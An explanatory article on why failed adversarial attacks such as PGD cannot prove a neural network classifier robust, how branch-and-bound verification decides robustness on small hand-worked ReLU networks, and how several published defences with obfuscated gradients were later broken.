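# Why a failed adversarial attack proves nothing about a neural network's robustness, and how exhaustive verification can

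## Background: what an attack shows and what a proof shows

A neural network classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one class from a fixed list. Its developers adjust its many numerical parameters until it labels a set of training examples well, rather than writing rules for telling the classes apart. Researchers have known since about 2013 that such a network can label ordinary images accurately and still mislabel an image that differs from one of them by an amount no person would notice. They call the altered image an adversarial example, and they call the network robust at an image if no small alteration to that image makes the network mislabel it.

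Researchers check robustness with adversarial attacks, which search for an alteration to the input that causes the network to make an error, and with formal verification, which tries to prove that no such alteration exists. Verification is the older idea. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu et al., 2019) traces it to a 2001 method for very simple networks, but dates the first results on non-trivial networks to around 2017. Attacks take far less computation, and most published claims of robustness have relied on them.

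### Scores, margins and perturbation regions

A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy took an image that the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled correctly and changed every number in it by 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The picture looked the same, but the network's answer changed from "panda" to "gibbon" (the labels given in the 2019 review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*).

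Two definitions make the question precise. The perturbation region is the set of all inputs that the adversary may use. For images it usually contains every image in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than some small number ε (epsilon). The margin h(x) measures how safely the network gets an input x right:

h(x) = (score of the correct class at x) − (highest score of any other class at x)

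If a network gave the panda image a score of 6 for "panda", 4 for "gibbon" and less for everything else, the margin would be 2. The network is robust at the original image if the following statement is true:

**For every x in the region, h(x) > 0.**

It is not robust if the negation is true:

**There is an x in the region with h(x) ≤ 0.**

An x of this second kind is a counterexample, also called an adversarial example. A tie between two classes counts as a failure here, though some authors allow it. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Li, Xie and Li (2020), frames the same question as an optimisation problem, which is to find the smallest margin in the region and check its sign.

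### Why testing can refute robustness but rarely establish it

The two statements need very different evidence, and a single input is enough to settle the second. Anyone who doubts a counterexample can check that it lies in the region, run the network on it and read the scores. The annual competition for verification software relies on this check. When two tools disagree, the tool that reports a violation has to supply the offending input, and the organisers run the network on it (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

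The first statement is about every input in the region. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers each. If the adversary may move each number up or down by at most two brightness levels, most numbers can take five values, and the region holds about 5³⁰⁷², or 10²¹⁴⁷, images. Verifiers normally treat pixel values as continuous, so the region contains infinitely many inputs.

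Bunel and colleagues quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark about software in general that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". Random sampling, for example, is unlikely to find rare failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. A failure this rare can still matter, because an adversary does not choose inputs at random.

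Tests can prove robustness when we know enough about the inputs between the tested ones. Take a two-class classifier whose margin is a linear function, h(x) = w·x + b, where w is a list of weights, one per pixel. Increasing a given pixel then either always raises the margin or always lowers it. The worst input in the region changes every pixel by ε in the direction that lowers the margin, which reduces the margin by exactly ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With weights 2 and −1 and ε = 0.1, the reduction is 0.3. If the margin at the original input is 1, this one calculation proves that it is at least 0.7 everywhere in the region. Goodfellow and colleagues note that their one-step attack is exact in this case. They tried it on a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error, and at ε = 0.25 the error rose to 99%.

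Weaker knowledge can also be enough for a proof. Suppose we can prove that the margin never changes by more than L per unit of distance between inputs (L is called a Lipschitz constant). Then a margin above L·ε at the original input rules out a counterexample anywhere in the region. For ordinary deep networks, however, the smallest L we can prove is often so large that the test fails even where the network is robust.

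Many deep networks are piecewise linear. Their only non-linear component is often the ReLU, the function max(0, z), which is a straight line on either side of zero. The perturbation region of such a network divides into finitely many pieces, and on each piece the scores are linear functions of the input. Exhaustive verification depends on this fact because it reduces an infinite set of inputs to a finite, though often enormous, set of cases.

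### How the standard attack works

The usual attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard test. It starts at the original input or at a random point in the region. It then computes the gradient of the margin, ∇h, which gives for each pixel the direction in which a small change would raise the margin. The attack moves every pixel a small step α the other way, and repeats:

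xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ − α · sign(∇h(xₜ)) )

The symbol Π is the projection, which brings the result back into the region. For the pixel-by-pixel limit, this means clipping. If a pixel starts at 0.50, ε is 0.03 and α is 0.01, three steps upward take it to 0.53. A fourth would take it to 0.54, so the projection returns it to 0.53. If the margin reaches zero or less at any step, the attack has found a counterexample. If it finds none within a fixed number of steps, it can start again from another random point, which is called a random restart.

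Mądry and colleagues wrote the update so that the attack raises a training loss instead of lowering the margin. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) explains that this can make the attack fail, because the gradient of the usual loss shrinks as the network becomes more confident, and at some point the computer rounds it to zero. The attack then has no direction to move in. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant can produce this effect without changing any of its answers. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 network on which PGD was ineffective for this reason, and dividing the scores by a constant gave a much more accurate estimate of its robustness.

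Even with a good gradient, PGD only has local information. It follows the gradient from its starting point, and the point where it stops may not be the worst case in the region. Restarting from different points reduces this problem. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. That conjecture is reasonable, but the region may still contain points that such attacks miss. They acknowledged that their exploration "does not preclude the existence of some isolated maxima", meaning points where the loss is much higher.

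### Soundness and completeness

Soundness and completeness are terms from logic that describe how far one can trust a method's answers. Roughly, *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a method as sound if every property it declares true is true, and as complete if it declares every true property true, given enough time. A sound method therefore never certifies a network that has a counterexample in the region, and a complete method eventually certifies any network that has none.

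Usage varies, which can confuse a newcomer. Bunel and colleagues use "unsound" for methods that can only refute properties, such as attacks. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) adds that a complete method must never answer "unknown", and treats the guarantee that it finishes as a separate requirement. Under the definitions of Szász and colleagues, the main methods compare like this:

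| Method | Possible answers | Sound? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | counterexample, or nothing found | yes, because it never declares robustness | no |
| Incomplete verifier | robust, or unknown | yes | no |
| Complete verifier | robust, or counterexample | yes | yes |
| Attack read as a prover | counterexample, or "nothing found, so robust" | no | yes |

An incomplete verifier replaces the network with something easier to analyse that includes all of its real behaviour. The simplest version starts with the range of values each pixel can take and computes, layer by layer, a range that must contain each later value in the network. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest of every other class, the network is robust at that input. If the ranges overlap, there may be a counterexample, or the ranges may be too wide. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026),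 a text on the theory of deep learning, compares this limitation to that of attacks, since a failed search may have missed a counterexample and a loose certificate may fail on a robust network.

When a complete verifier gets "unknown" for a region, it typically splits the region into smaller ones, where the ranges are tighter, and continues until it has settled every part. This procedure is called branch and bound. Verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks, and in the worst case the known methods take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. In practice, users set a time limit, and a run that reaches it has neither proved nor refuted robustness.

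As the last row of the table shows, a method can be complete without being sound. Szász and colleagues observe that any heuristic search for adversarial examples becomes complete if it answers "robust" whenever it finds nothing. When the network is robust, there is no counterexample to find, so the method always answers correctly. But it also answers "robust" when a counterexample exists and the search misses it, so it is not sound. A program that always answered "robust" without examining the network would be complete in the same sense. Szász and colleagues add the condition that the search must run on the network exactly as deployed, because rounding on a different machine could produce a counterexample that the deployed network does not have.

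So whether a search is sound depends on what its user concludes when it fails. "No counterexample found in 1,000 steps from 20 starting points" may be an accurate report, but it is a mistake to conclude from it that the network is robust.

### Attacked accuracy and certified accuracy

Researchers usually report robustness as a percentage over a set of test images. The number they would like to have is the true robust accuracy: the share of images that the network classifies correctly throughout the perturbation region. Attacked accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and that a given attack fails to break. Every truly robust image is in this group, along with any image whose counterexample the attack missed, so attacked accuracy can only be too high. Certified accuracy is the share that the network classifies correctly and that a sound verifier proves robust. It leaves out robust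 images that the verifier could not settle, so it can only be too low:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ attacked accuracy

A better attack lowers the upper figure, and a better verifier raises the lower one. *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues) describes the images in between as hard instances, for which no attack has succeeded and no verifier has proved robustness.

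The gap can be small or very large. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained pairs of networks with the same architecture. They trained the "teacher" to resist attacks, and the "student" both to imitate the teacher and to be easy to verify. They then measured attacked accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard bundle of four attacks that Croce and Hein devised, and certified accuracy with a complete verifier. On CIFAR-10, with changes of at most 2/255 per pixel value, the results were:

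| Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Attacked accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| Teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |

The student's true robust accuracy lies between 65.08% and 68.39%. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the gap for another student was only 0.02 percentage points at ε = 0.1. The teacher's true figure on CIFAR-10 could be almost anything up to 72.41%. The teacher has the higher attacked accuracy, but the student has a much higher certified accuracy. The teacher's certified figure of "about 0%" comes from a test in which Melis and colleagues tried to verify ten images with a limit of 1,000 seconds, and the verifier proved none of them. This result isn't evidence that the teacher is weak, and it may well be more robust than its student, though nobody has shown this.

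### What a certificate covers

A certificate of this kind is local, meaning that it covers one network, one input and one perturbation region. A proof that covers changes of up to 2/255 to one photograph of a panda does not extend to another photograph or to changes of 3/255. Certified accuracy on a test set estimates how often proofs would succeed on similar images, but gives no guarantee for any particular new image.

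Demanding robustness at every possible input cannot remove this limit. A classifier that gives more than one answer must have a boundary where it switches between them, and right next to that boundary a tiny change in the input is enough to alter the answer. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a global form of certification that avoids this problem by letting the classifier abstain near such boundaries.

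They also warn that a certificate doesn't show that the network's answer is right. Researchers know the correct class for each test image and can require the network to output it throughout the region, but in deployment the correct class is unknown, so a verifier can only prove that the answer stays the same. If an attacker altered the image before the network received it, the certificate may apply to a wrong answer. Cullen and colleagues give the extreme example of a useless classifier that assigns every input to the same class, and can therefore be certified on every input.

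The shape of the region also limits what the proof covers. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees or shifting it sideways can change many pixels by far more than ε, so the altered picture usually lies outside the region and the proof does not apply to it. Carlini and colleagues accept that robustness to small pixel changes does not imply robustness to more realistic threats. They still defend the narrow definition, arguing that it is precise enough to work with and that a network that fails even this test will almost certainly fail the realistic ones too.

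## A small network worked by hand: the attack fails and the search decides

A network with one input and three ReLUs is small enough to attack and verify with pencil and paper. Let the original input be x = 0, and let the adversary change it by up to 10, so that the perturbation region is the interval from −10 to 10. The three ReLUs combine into one function:

b(x) = ReLU(x − 6) − 2·ReLU(x − 7) + ReLU(x − 8)

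The graph of b is flat at 0 except for one triangular bump between x = 6 and x = 8. Up to x = 6 all three ReLUs are off. Between 6 and 7 only the first is on, and b climbs from 0 to 1. At 7 the second switches on and reverses the slope, so b falls back to 0 at x = 8. There the third switches on and cancels the remaining slope, so b stays at 0.

Now take two classifiers that choose between two classes. Both give the correct class a score of 1 at every input. Network A gives the wrong class a score of 0.9·b(x), and network B gives it 1.2·b(x). Their margins are:

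A: h(x) = 1 − 0.9·b(x)

B: h(x) = 1 − 1.2·b(x)

Away from the bump, both margins equal 1. At x = 7, A's margin reaches its minimum, 0.1, so A is robust. B's margin there is −0.2, so B is not robust. Every x within 1/6 of 7 is a counterexample for B, because b is at least 5/6 there.

### What the attack reports

PGD starts at the original input, x = 0. All three ReLUs are off there, so a small change in x does not affect the margin, and the gradient is zero. PGD moves by the sign of the gradient, which is also zero, so it stays in place. After a thousand steps it is still at x = 0 with a margin of 1 and has found no counterexample.

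The attack gives this report for both networks. Outside the interval from 6 to 8, A and B have the same margin and the same gradient at every input, so an attack that never tests an input in that interval cannot distinguish them. Any rule that judges robustness from the attack's results must give both networks the same verdict, which will be wrong for one of them.

Random restarts help. The bump takes up 2 units of a region 20 units long, so a random starting point has a 10% chance of landing on it. From there the gradient points towards x = 7 on both sides, and small steps soon bring the attack close enough to find a counterexample for B. The probability that twenty random starts all miss the bump is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12.

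Twenty misses are some evidence that the network is A. If a coin toss had decided between A and B, the misses would raise the probability of A from 50% to about 89%. But this figure depends on the width of the bump, and for a trained network nobody knows how wide the dangerous parts of the region are, or whether there are any.

The attack also gets much weaker as the number of inputs grows. Here is a version of B with d inputs, each between −10 and 10:

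h(x₁, …, x_d) = 1 − 1.2·ReLU( b(x₁) + … + b(x_d) − (d − 1) )

No single b can exceed 1, so the outer ReLU turns on only if every input is near 7. More exactly, the distances of the d inputs from 7 must add up to less than 1. The set of such points has volume 2ᵈ/d!, and the whole region has volume 20ᵈ, so the share of the region with a useful gradient is

1 / (10ᵈ · d!)

The chance that a random start succeeds is 10% for one input, as before, 1 in 200 for two, 1 in 6,000 for three, and about 3 in 10¹⁷ for ten. With ten inputs, an attack that tried a million random starts per second would need over a thousand years, on average, to succeed. A counterexample still exists where all ten inputs equal 7.

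Nobody would train a network like this one, and with a single input anyone could find the bump by plotting the margin. But the difficulty is general. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (De Palma, Bunel et al., 2021) points out that a network's margin is not convex, meaning roughly that it need not be shaped like a single bowl, so a local search such as PGD may miss its lowest point.

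### Bounding the margin with intervals

A verifier starts with the whole region instead of a point. The simplest way to bound the margin is to calculate ranges layer by layer, a method known as interval arithmetic. If x lies between −10 and 10, then x − 6 lies between −16 and 4, and ReLU(x − 6) lies between 0 and 4. Similarly, ReLU(x − 7) lies between 0 and 3, and ReLU(x − 8) lies between 0 and 2.

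The largest value of b that these ranges allow is 4 − 2·0 + 2 = 6. The margin of A is therefore at least 1 − 0.9·6 = −4.4. This bound is correct but doesn't rule out a counterexample. The true minimum margin is 0.1.

The bound is so loose because interval arithmetic treats the terms as if each had its own x, so it combines values that cannot occur together. The first ReLU equals 4 only at x = 10, while the second equals 0 only when x is at most 7.

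This is known as the dependency problem. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018), which introduced the verifier ReluVal, has an example with two inputs: the distance to an intruding aircraft (x), between 4 and 6, and its angle of approach (y), between 1 and 5. One hidden unit computes 2x + 3y, another computes x + y, and the output is the first minus the second. Interval arithmetic puts the output between 0 and 22, which is too wide to prove that it never exceeds 20. ReluVal instead carries the formulas through the network, so the output simplifies to x + 2y, which lies between 6 and 16. Splitting the range of angles in half and bounding each half separately also works, because interval arithmetic then gives at most 20.

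Carrying formulas works perfectly in that example because both ReLUs stay on throughout. In A and B, each ReLU is on in one part of the region and off in another, so no single formula describes it unless we split the region.

### The tree for network A

The search splits the region at the points where the ReLUs switch: 6, 7 and 8. It produces seven sub-problems in all, counting the original region:

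| Node | Values of x | ReLUs that are on | Interval bound on the margin of A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 to 10 | varies | −4.4 | split at 6 |
| 2 | −10 to 6 | none | 1 | proved |
| 3 | 6 to 10 | first; the others vary | −4.4 | split at 7 |
| 4 | 6 to 7 | first | 0.1 | proved |
| 5 | 7 to 10 | first and second; the third varies | −4.4 | split at 8 |
| 6 | 7 to 8 | first and second | −0.8 | proved, exact minimum 0.1 |
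| 7 | 8 to 10 | all three | −2.6 | proved, exact minimum 1 |

Nodes 2, 4, 6 and 7 are the leaves of the tree, and together they cover the interval from −10 to 10. Interval bounds are enough to decide nodes 2 and 4. The interval bound is still negative on nodes 6 and 7, but no ReLU changes state inside either of them, so the margin is linear on each and we can find its minimum exactly.

On node 6, the first two ReLUs are on and the third is off, so b(x) = (x − 6) − 2(x − 7) = 8 − x. The margin is 1 − 0.9(8 − x), which has a minimum of 0.1 at x = 7. On node 7, all three ReLUs are on, so b(x) = (x − 6) − 2(x − 7) + (x − 8) = 0 and the margin is 1 throughout. The margin is positive on all four leaves, which proves that A is robust.

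### The same tree for network B

The same splits lead to a counterexample for B. The interval bound for the whole region is now 1 − 1.2·6 = −6.2, which is again inconclusive. The margin on node 2 is 1, as before. On node 4 it is 1 − 1.2(x − 6), which falls to −0.2 at x = 7. The verifier runs the network on x = 7, confirms that the margin is negative and stops without checking inputs above 7.

The tree can work for both networks because it splits on ReLUs, and A and B have the same ReLUs. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) uses this to save work when developers change a network slightly after verifying it. Its worked example has two inputs and four ReLUs. The first proof starts from an inconclusive bound of −7 and takes a tree of nine nodes. To check the altered network, the verifier starts from the old tree's five leaves, which together cover all inputs, and needs five bound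 calculations instead of nine. After it removes a split that had helped little, it needs only three.

### Tighter bounds and better splits

The seven-node tree is larger than necessary. If the search splits A at 7 first, interval arithmetic proves the left half immediately, because only the first ReLU can be on there and its output cannot exceed 1. One more split, at 8, settles the right half, so the tree has five nodes.

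A tighter relaxation shrinks it further. Many verifiers use the triangle relaxation. Suppose a ReLU's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The relaxation then allows the output y to be any value that satisfies three inequalities:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

Between l and u, the graph of the ReLU is a bent line. The third inequality joins its two ends with a straight line, and the three inequalities together enclose a triangle. The whole graph lies in the triangle, so a lower bound calculated this way is never above the true minimum. Unlike intervals, the triangle also relates y to z, and therefore the different ReLUs to x.

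For A, the triangle relaxation raises the bound on the whole region only slightly, from −4.4 to −3.59, but after a single split at 7 it gives a bound of exactly 0.1 on both halves. The proof then takes three nodes. Bunel and colleagues give an example that takes only one. Their toy network has inputs x₁ and x₂ between −2 and 2 and output −ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂), and the task is to prove that the output stays above −5. Intervals give a lower bound of −8, while the triangle relaxation gives −4, the true minimum, so the verifier doesn't need to split.

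A relaxation also produces a candidate counterexample, the input at which its lower bound occurs. De Palma and colleagues describe a verifier that runs the real network on each such input. For both A and B, the triangle relaxation over the whole region reaches its lower bound at x = 7. This is a real counterexample for B, so the verifier can stop before splitting anything. For A, the real margin at x = 7 is 0.1, so the candidate is spurious and the search continues.

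In the ten-input version, the worst point of the triangle relaxation has all ten inputs equal to 7. A verifier that tries this candidate disproves robustness in its first step, whereas PGD would need about 4 × 10¹⁶ random starts. Replacing 1.2 with 0.9 makes the network robust, and a verifier can prove this by splitting each input at 7. In each of the resulting 2¹⁰ = 1,024 regions, the relaxation guarantees that no b exceeds 1, so the margin is at least 0.1.

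Some networks are harder to verify than this one. Here, the bump peaks exactly where a ReLU switches, and the relaxation happens to lead directly to that peak. The number of regions also doubles with each added input, so thirty inputs would give about a billion regions.

The choice of splits affects the size of the search tree, and many papers study how to make it. In the worked example from *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, splitting the ReLUs in a better order cuts the tree from nine nodes to five. In *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Lu and Kumar (2019) trained a second neural network to pick the splits, which roughly halved the number of branches compared with the best hand-designed rule. An unverified network can safely choose the splits because a poor choice slows the search but cannot make its answer wrong.

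### The algorithm

The procedure above is branch and bound. For a ReLU network it looks like this:

```
open := [the whole perturbation region]

while open is not empty:
    take a sub-problem P out of open
    L := lower bound on the margin over P, from a relaxation
    if L > 0:
        P is proved; continue with the next sub-problem

    x := a candidate input from the perturbation region
    if h(x) ≤ 0:
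        return "not robust", with counterexample x

    if some ReLU could be either on or off in P:
        choose one, and let z be its input
        add to open: the part of P where z ≥ 0
        add to open: the part of P where z ≤ 0
    else:
        minimise h over P exactly, by linear programming
        if P contains no input, or the minimum is above 0:
            P is proved
        else:
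            return "not robust", with the minimising input

return "robust"
```

The algorithm leaves three choices open: which sub-problem to take next, how to calculate the bound, and which ReLU to split. Bunel and colleagues showed that many earlier, seemingly different verifiers are versions of this algorithm with different choices.

They also describe a more general form that finds the minimum margin itself. It records the lowest margin found so far at any actual input and discards every sub-problem whose lower bound is above that value, since the minimum cannot be there. Setting this record to zero at the start turns the general form into the test above, which determines only the sign of the minimum.

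The candidate x can come from anywhere, including an attack. *Optimization and Abstraction* (Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues, 2019) describes a verifier called Charon that runs a gradient-based attack on each sub-region before it attempts a proof. If the attack succeeds, Charon stops. If it fails, Charon uses the point where the attack ended to help choose the relaxation and the next split, but does not count the failure as evidence of robustness.

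Splitting also makes the attack more reliable. A random start in the whole region has a 10% chance of landing on the bump in B. The chance rises to 50% in the part from 6 to 10, and almost every start succeeds in the part from 6 to 7.

### Why the search must end

Suppose the network has n ReLUs. Each split fixes the state of one more ReLU, so no path through the tree has more than n splits. The tree therefore has at most 2ⁿ leaves, one for each activation pattern, and at most 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 nodes. The algorithm handles each node once, so it terminates.

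We still have to show that the answer is right. At a leaf that relaxation alone has not settled, every ReLU is either on and passes its input through unchanged, or off and outputs 0. Each score is then a linear function of the input plus a constant. The leaf contains the inputs that satisfy the original region's linear inequalities and one more for each ReLU the search has split. Minimizing a linear function under linear inequalities is a linear program, which standard algorithms can solve exactly. They return either the minimum and an input where it occurs, or a proof that no input satisfies all the inequalities.

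If the minimum at some leaf is zero or negative, the input that attains it is a real counterexample, because the linear function and the network agree on that leaf. If the margin is positive at every leaf, it is positive on the whole region, because the two parts of each split together cover the sub-problem they came from. Inputs exactly on a boundary belong to both parts, which does not affect the result.

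With more than two classes, the margin depends on the highest of several rival scores, so it may not be linear even at a leaf. The verifier can then solve one linear program for each rival class and take the lowest result.

The search usually checks far fewer patterns than the bound of 2ⁿ. Three ReLUs allow eight patterns, but only four occur in A and B. For instance, the third ReLU cannot be on while the first is off, because x would have to be above 8 and below 6. The search also stops splitting a region once a relaxation settles it, and that region may contain many patterns. *Learning to Split* (2025), a paper on choosing splits, adds that a verifier can skip any ReLU whose state it can deduce from its existing bounds.

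### What the proof assumes

The argument applies only to piecewise-linear networks. These can contain ordinary ReLUs, convolutions, max pooling (which outputs the largest of several values) and leaky ReLUs (which have a small slope where the ordinary ReLU is flat). They cannot contain smooth activation functions such as tanh, which has an S-shaped graph.

The perturbation region must be bounded and have flat sides. Limiting the change to each pixel gives such a region. Limiting the straight-line distance between two images gives a ball. Its surface is curved, so minimising a linear function at a leaf is no longer a linear program.

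The verifier must also enforce the split constraints when it solves a leaf. At node 6 of the tree for A, the margin is 1 − 0.9(8 − x), but this formula is valid only for x between 7 and 8. If the verifier fixed the ReLUs in the right states but minimised over the whole region from −10 to 10, it would get −15.2 at x = −10, where the real margin is 1.

*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) shows that this mistake is easy to make. The paper aims to compute bounds on graphics processors with bound propagation, a fast method that fixes each split ReLU in its chosen state but does not check whether the chosen states are compatible. Its example is a network that outputs ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) for x between −1 and 1. The output is always 0, so the property "the output is never negative" is true.

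Splitting both ReLUs gives four cases. Two are possible, and the bound is 0 in both. The other two contain no inputs, because they require x to be both negative and non-negative. In one of these, the first ReLU is off and the second is on, so the output formula is −x and the method reports a lower bound of −1. The verifier cannot resolve this empty case because no ReLU is left to split. Its bounds are still valid, so it remains sound, but it is no longer complete.

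A linear program that includes both constraints shows that the case is empty. Xu and colleagues proved that checking such leaves with linear programming restores completeness, and their verifier uses this slower method only when the fast one stops making progress. They note that earlier work had usually assumed completeness.

Finally, the proof assumes exact arithmetic, whereas ordinary computer arithmetic rounds the result of almost every operation. Rounding hardly matters here because the true minimum is 0.1, but if the minimum were very close to zero, rounding could change its sign and therefore the answer.

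### Splitting inputs when the minimum is zero

A verifier can also split the inputs themselves, for example by repeatedly cutting the range of x in half, without regard to where the ReLUs switch. This is simple and works with any activation function, and Bunel and colleagues point out that it never creates impossible cases. Many verifiers use it for networks with few inputs. It is a poor choice for images, since halving the range of each of 3,072 pixel values once gives 2³⁰⁷² regions.

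On network A this method finishes. For a small interval from 7 to 7 + w, the interval bound on the margin is 0.1 − 0.9w, which is positive when w is less than 1/9. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* gives the general rule. If the calculated output range is never more than L times as wide as the input range, then cutting an input range of width w into N equal pieces leaves an error of at most 2Lw/N in the width of the output range. Increasing N can therefore make the error as small as one likes, but it may never reach zero.

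The search can run forever when the minimum margin is exactly zero. A third network, C, has h(x) = 1 − b(x). Its margin is 0 at x = 7 and positive everywhere else, so x = 7 is its only counterexample. The verifier repeatedly halves the region from −10 to 10, cutting first at 0, then at −5 and 5, and so on. It never cuts at 7, because 7 lies 17/20 of the way along the region and 17/20 can't be written as a fraction whose denominator is a power of two. One interval therefore always has 7 strictly inside it. If that interval ends at 7 + t, the interval bound on its margin is −t, which is negative however small t becomes, so the verifier never completes a proof. It never finds the counterexample either, because every cutting point and midpoint it tests has a positive margin, so it never stops.

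Counting a tie as acceptable does not help. C is then robust, and the verifier has to prove that the margin is at least 0, but all its bounds are still slightly below 0. Splitting on the ReLUs avoids the problem under either convention, because the linear program for the interval from 6 to 7 returns a minimum of exactly 0 at x = 7.

Smooth activation functions cause the same problem. Splitting the range of a tanh unit gives two shorter pieces that are still curved, so the search never reaches a leaf it can solve as a linear program and can only keep improving its bounds. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* therefore states that splitting on activations does not give a complete method for tanh or sigmoid networks.

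*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) deals with this in a related problem, where a verifier has to prove a statement about the probability of certain outputs. The paper assumes that the critical quantity is not exactly zero, because bounds that only converge to zero could never settle that case. It describes this as a mild restriction, since one can always demand a slightly stricter property instead.

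Anderson and colleagues accept a small tolerance, δ, in the other direction: Charon may return an input whose margin is still positive, as long as it is no greater than δ. They call the method δ-complete. Any network it reports as robust is robust, but the network may still classify a returned counterexample correctly. With δ = 0.01, Charon could stop on network C as soon as it tested a point close enough to 7. But it could also reject a robust network whose minimum margin is 0.005.

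### Finite regions, infinite inputs and coverage

Saying that an attack faces infinitely many inputs and a verifier only finitely many regions is a misleading summary of both methods.

Digital images are finite in number. If the adversary may change each value in a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8 brightness levels, a common setting in research, the region contains up to 17³⁰⁷² images, or about 10³⁷⁸⁰. Testing them all would be a complete verification method, but there are far too many to test. An attack that tries a few thousand of them covers a negligible fraction of the region, much as it would if the number were infinite.

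Activation patterns are also finite in number, but enumerating them is often just as infeasible. The smallest CIFAR-10 network that Xu and colleagues verified has 3,172 ReLUs, which allow up to about 10⁹⁵⁵ patterns. On the easiest group of properties, their verifier needed only about 2,600 branches on average, because a single bound can settle an enormous number of patterns.

*FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a different kind of region. The adversary may change only a few pixels, but by any amount. In a 28 by 28 image there are about 2.4 × 10¹² ways to choose five pixels, and each choice allows infinitely many images if pixel values are continuous. The verifier calculates one bound for a large family of choices and splits the family only if the bound is inconclusive. The families may overlap, but together they must include every choice. On fully connected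 networks, the verifier proved 87.2% of the candidate cases for five pixels, in 75 seconds on average.

A finite number of tests can prove something about infinitely many inputs if we know how fast the margin can change. For network A, we divide the region into 100 intervals, each 0.2 wide, and test their midpoints, −9.9, −9.7, and so on up to 9.9. The lowest margin among these samples is 0.19, at 6.9 and 7.1. Suppose we also know that A's margin never changes by more than 0.9 per unit of x. Every input in the region lies within 0.1 of a sample, so its margin is at most 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 below that sample's margin. The margin is therefore at least 0.19 − 0.09 = 0.10 throughout the region, so A is robust there.

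These 100 tests differ from 100 steps of an attack because the slope limit makes each test cover a whole interval. Without that limit, they would prove nothing about the inputs between the samples. We could add a few ReLUs to A that create a second, much steeper dip between 6.9 and 7.1 without changing the margin at either point. All 100 samples would give the same results as before, but the new network could have a counterexample at 7.

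The slope limit has to come from the network's weights, not from more samples. For A this is easy, because each ReLU's slope is always between 0 and 1. The slope of b = ReLU(x − 6) − 2·ReLU(x − 7) + ReLU(x − 8) must therefore lie between −2 and 2, and the margin cannot change by more than 1.8 per unit. This crude limit is just enough, since 0.19 − 0.18 is positive. With ten inputs, however, taking 100 samples along each would require 10²⁰ tests.

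## Published defences that resisted attacks and were then broken

Researchers who propose a defence, a change to a network or its training intended to make it robust, usually offer its attacked accuracy as evidence. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) checked this evidence for nine papers accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed robustness against an attacker who knows the whole network. Seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defence's design made the gradient useless to an attack. Their new attacks broke six of these seven defences completely and the other partly.

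One broken defence resized each image by a random amount and added a random border before classifying it. Its developers' strongest attack left an accuracy of 32.8% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They called an attack that covered more of the random choices "computationally impossible", but Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack and the accuracy fell to 0%. Another defence, PixelDefend, used a generative model to turn each input into a more typical-looking image before classification. Its developers reported 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, which Athalye and colleagues reduced to 9%. In both cases the attacks could change each pixel value by up to about 8 brightness levels out of 255.

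### How a defence stops the search but leaves the counterexamples

A one-input example shows how this can happen. Let the margin be h(x) = 0.25 − x, the original input 0 and ε = 0.3. PGD, the standard gradient attack, increases x until it passes 0.25, where the margin becomes negative. If the defence rounds x to the nearest tenth before it reaches the network, the margin becomes a staircase with zero gradient on each stair, so PGD stays at 0 and finds no adversarial input. But x = 0.3 is still within ε of the original input, and its margin is −0.05.

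The attacker can bypass the rounding by running the real network forwards but calculating the gradient as if the rounding step were not there. The gradient is then −1, as before, and PGD soon reaches 0.3. Athalye and colleagues used this idea against several defences with "shattered" gradients, meaning gradients that do not exist or are wrong.

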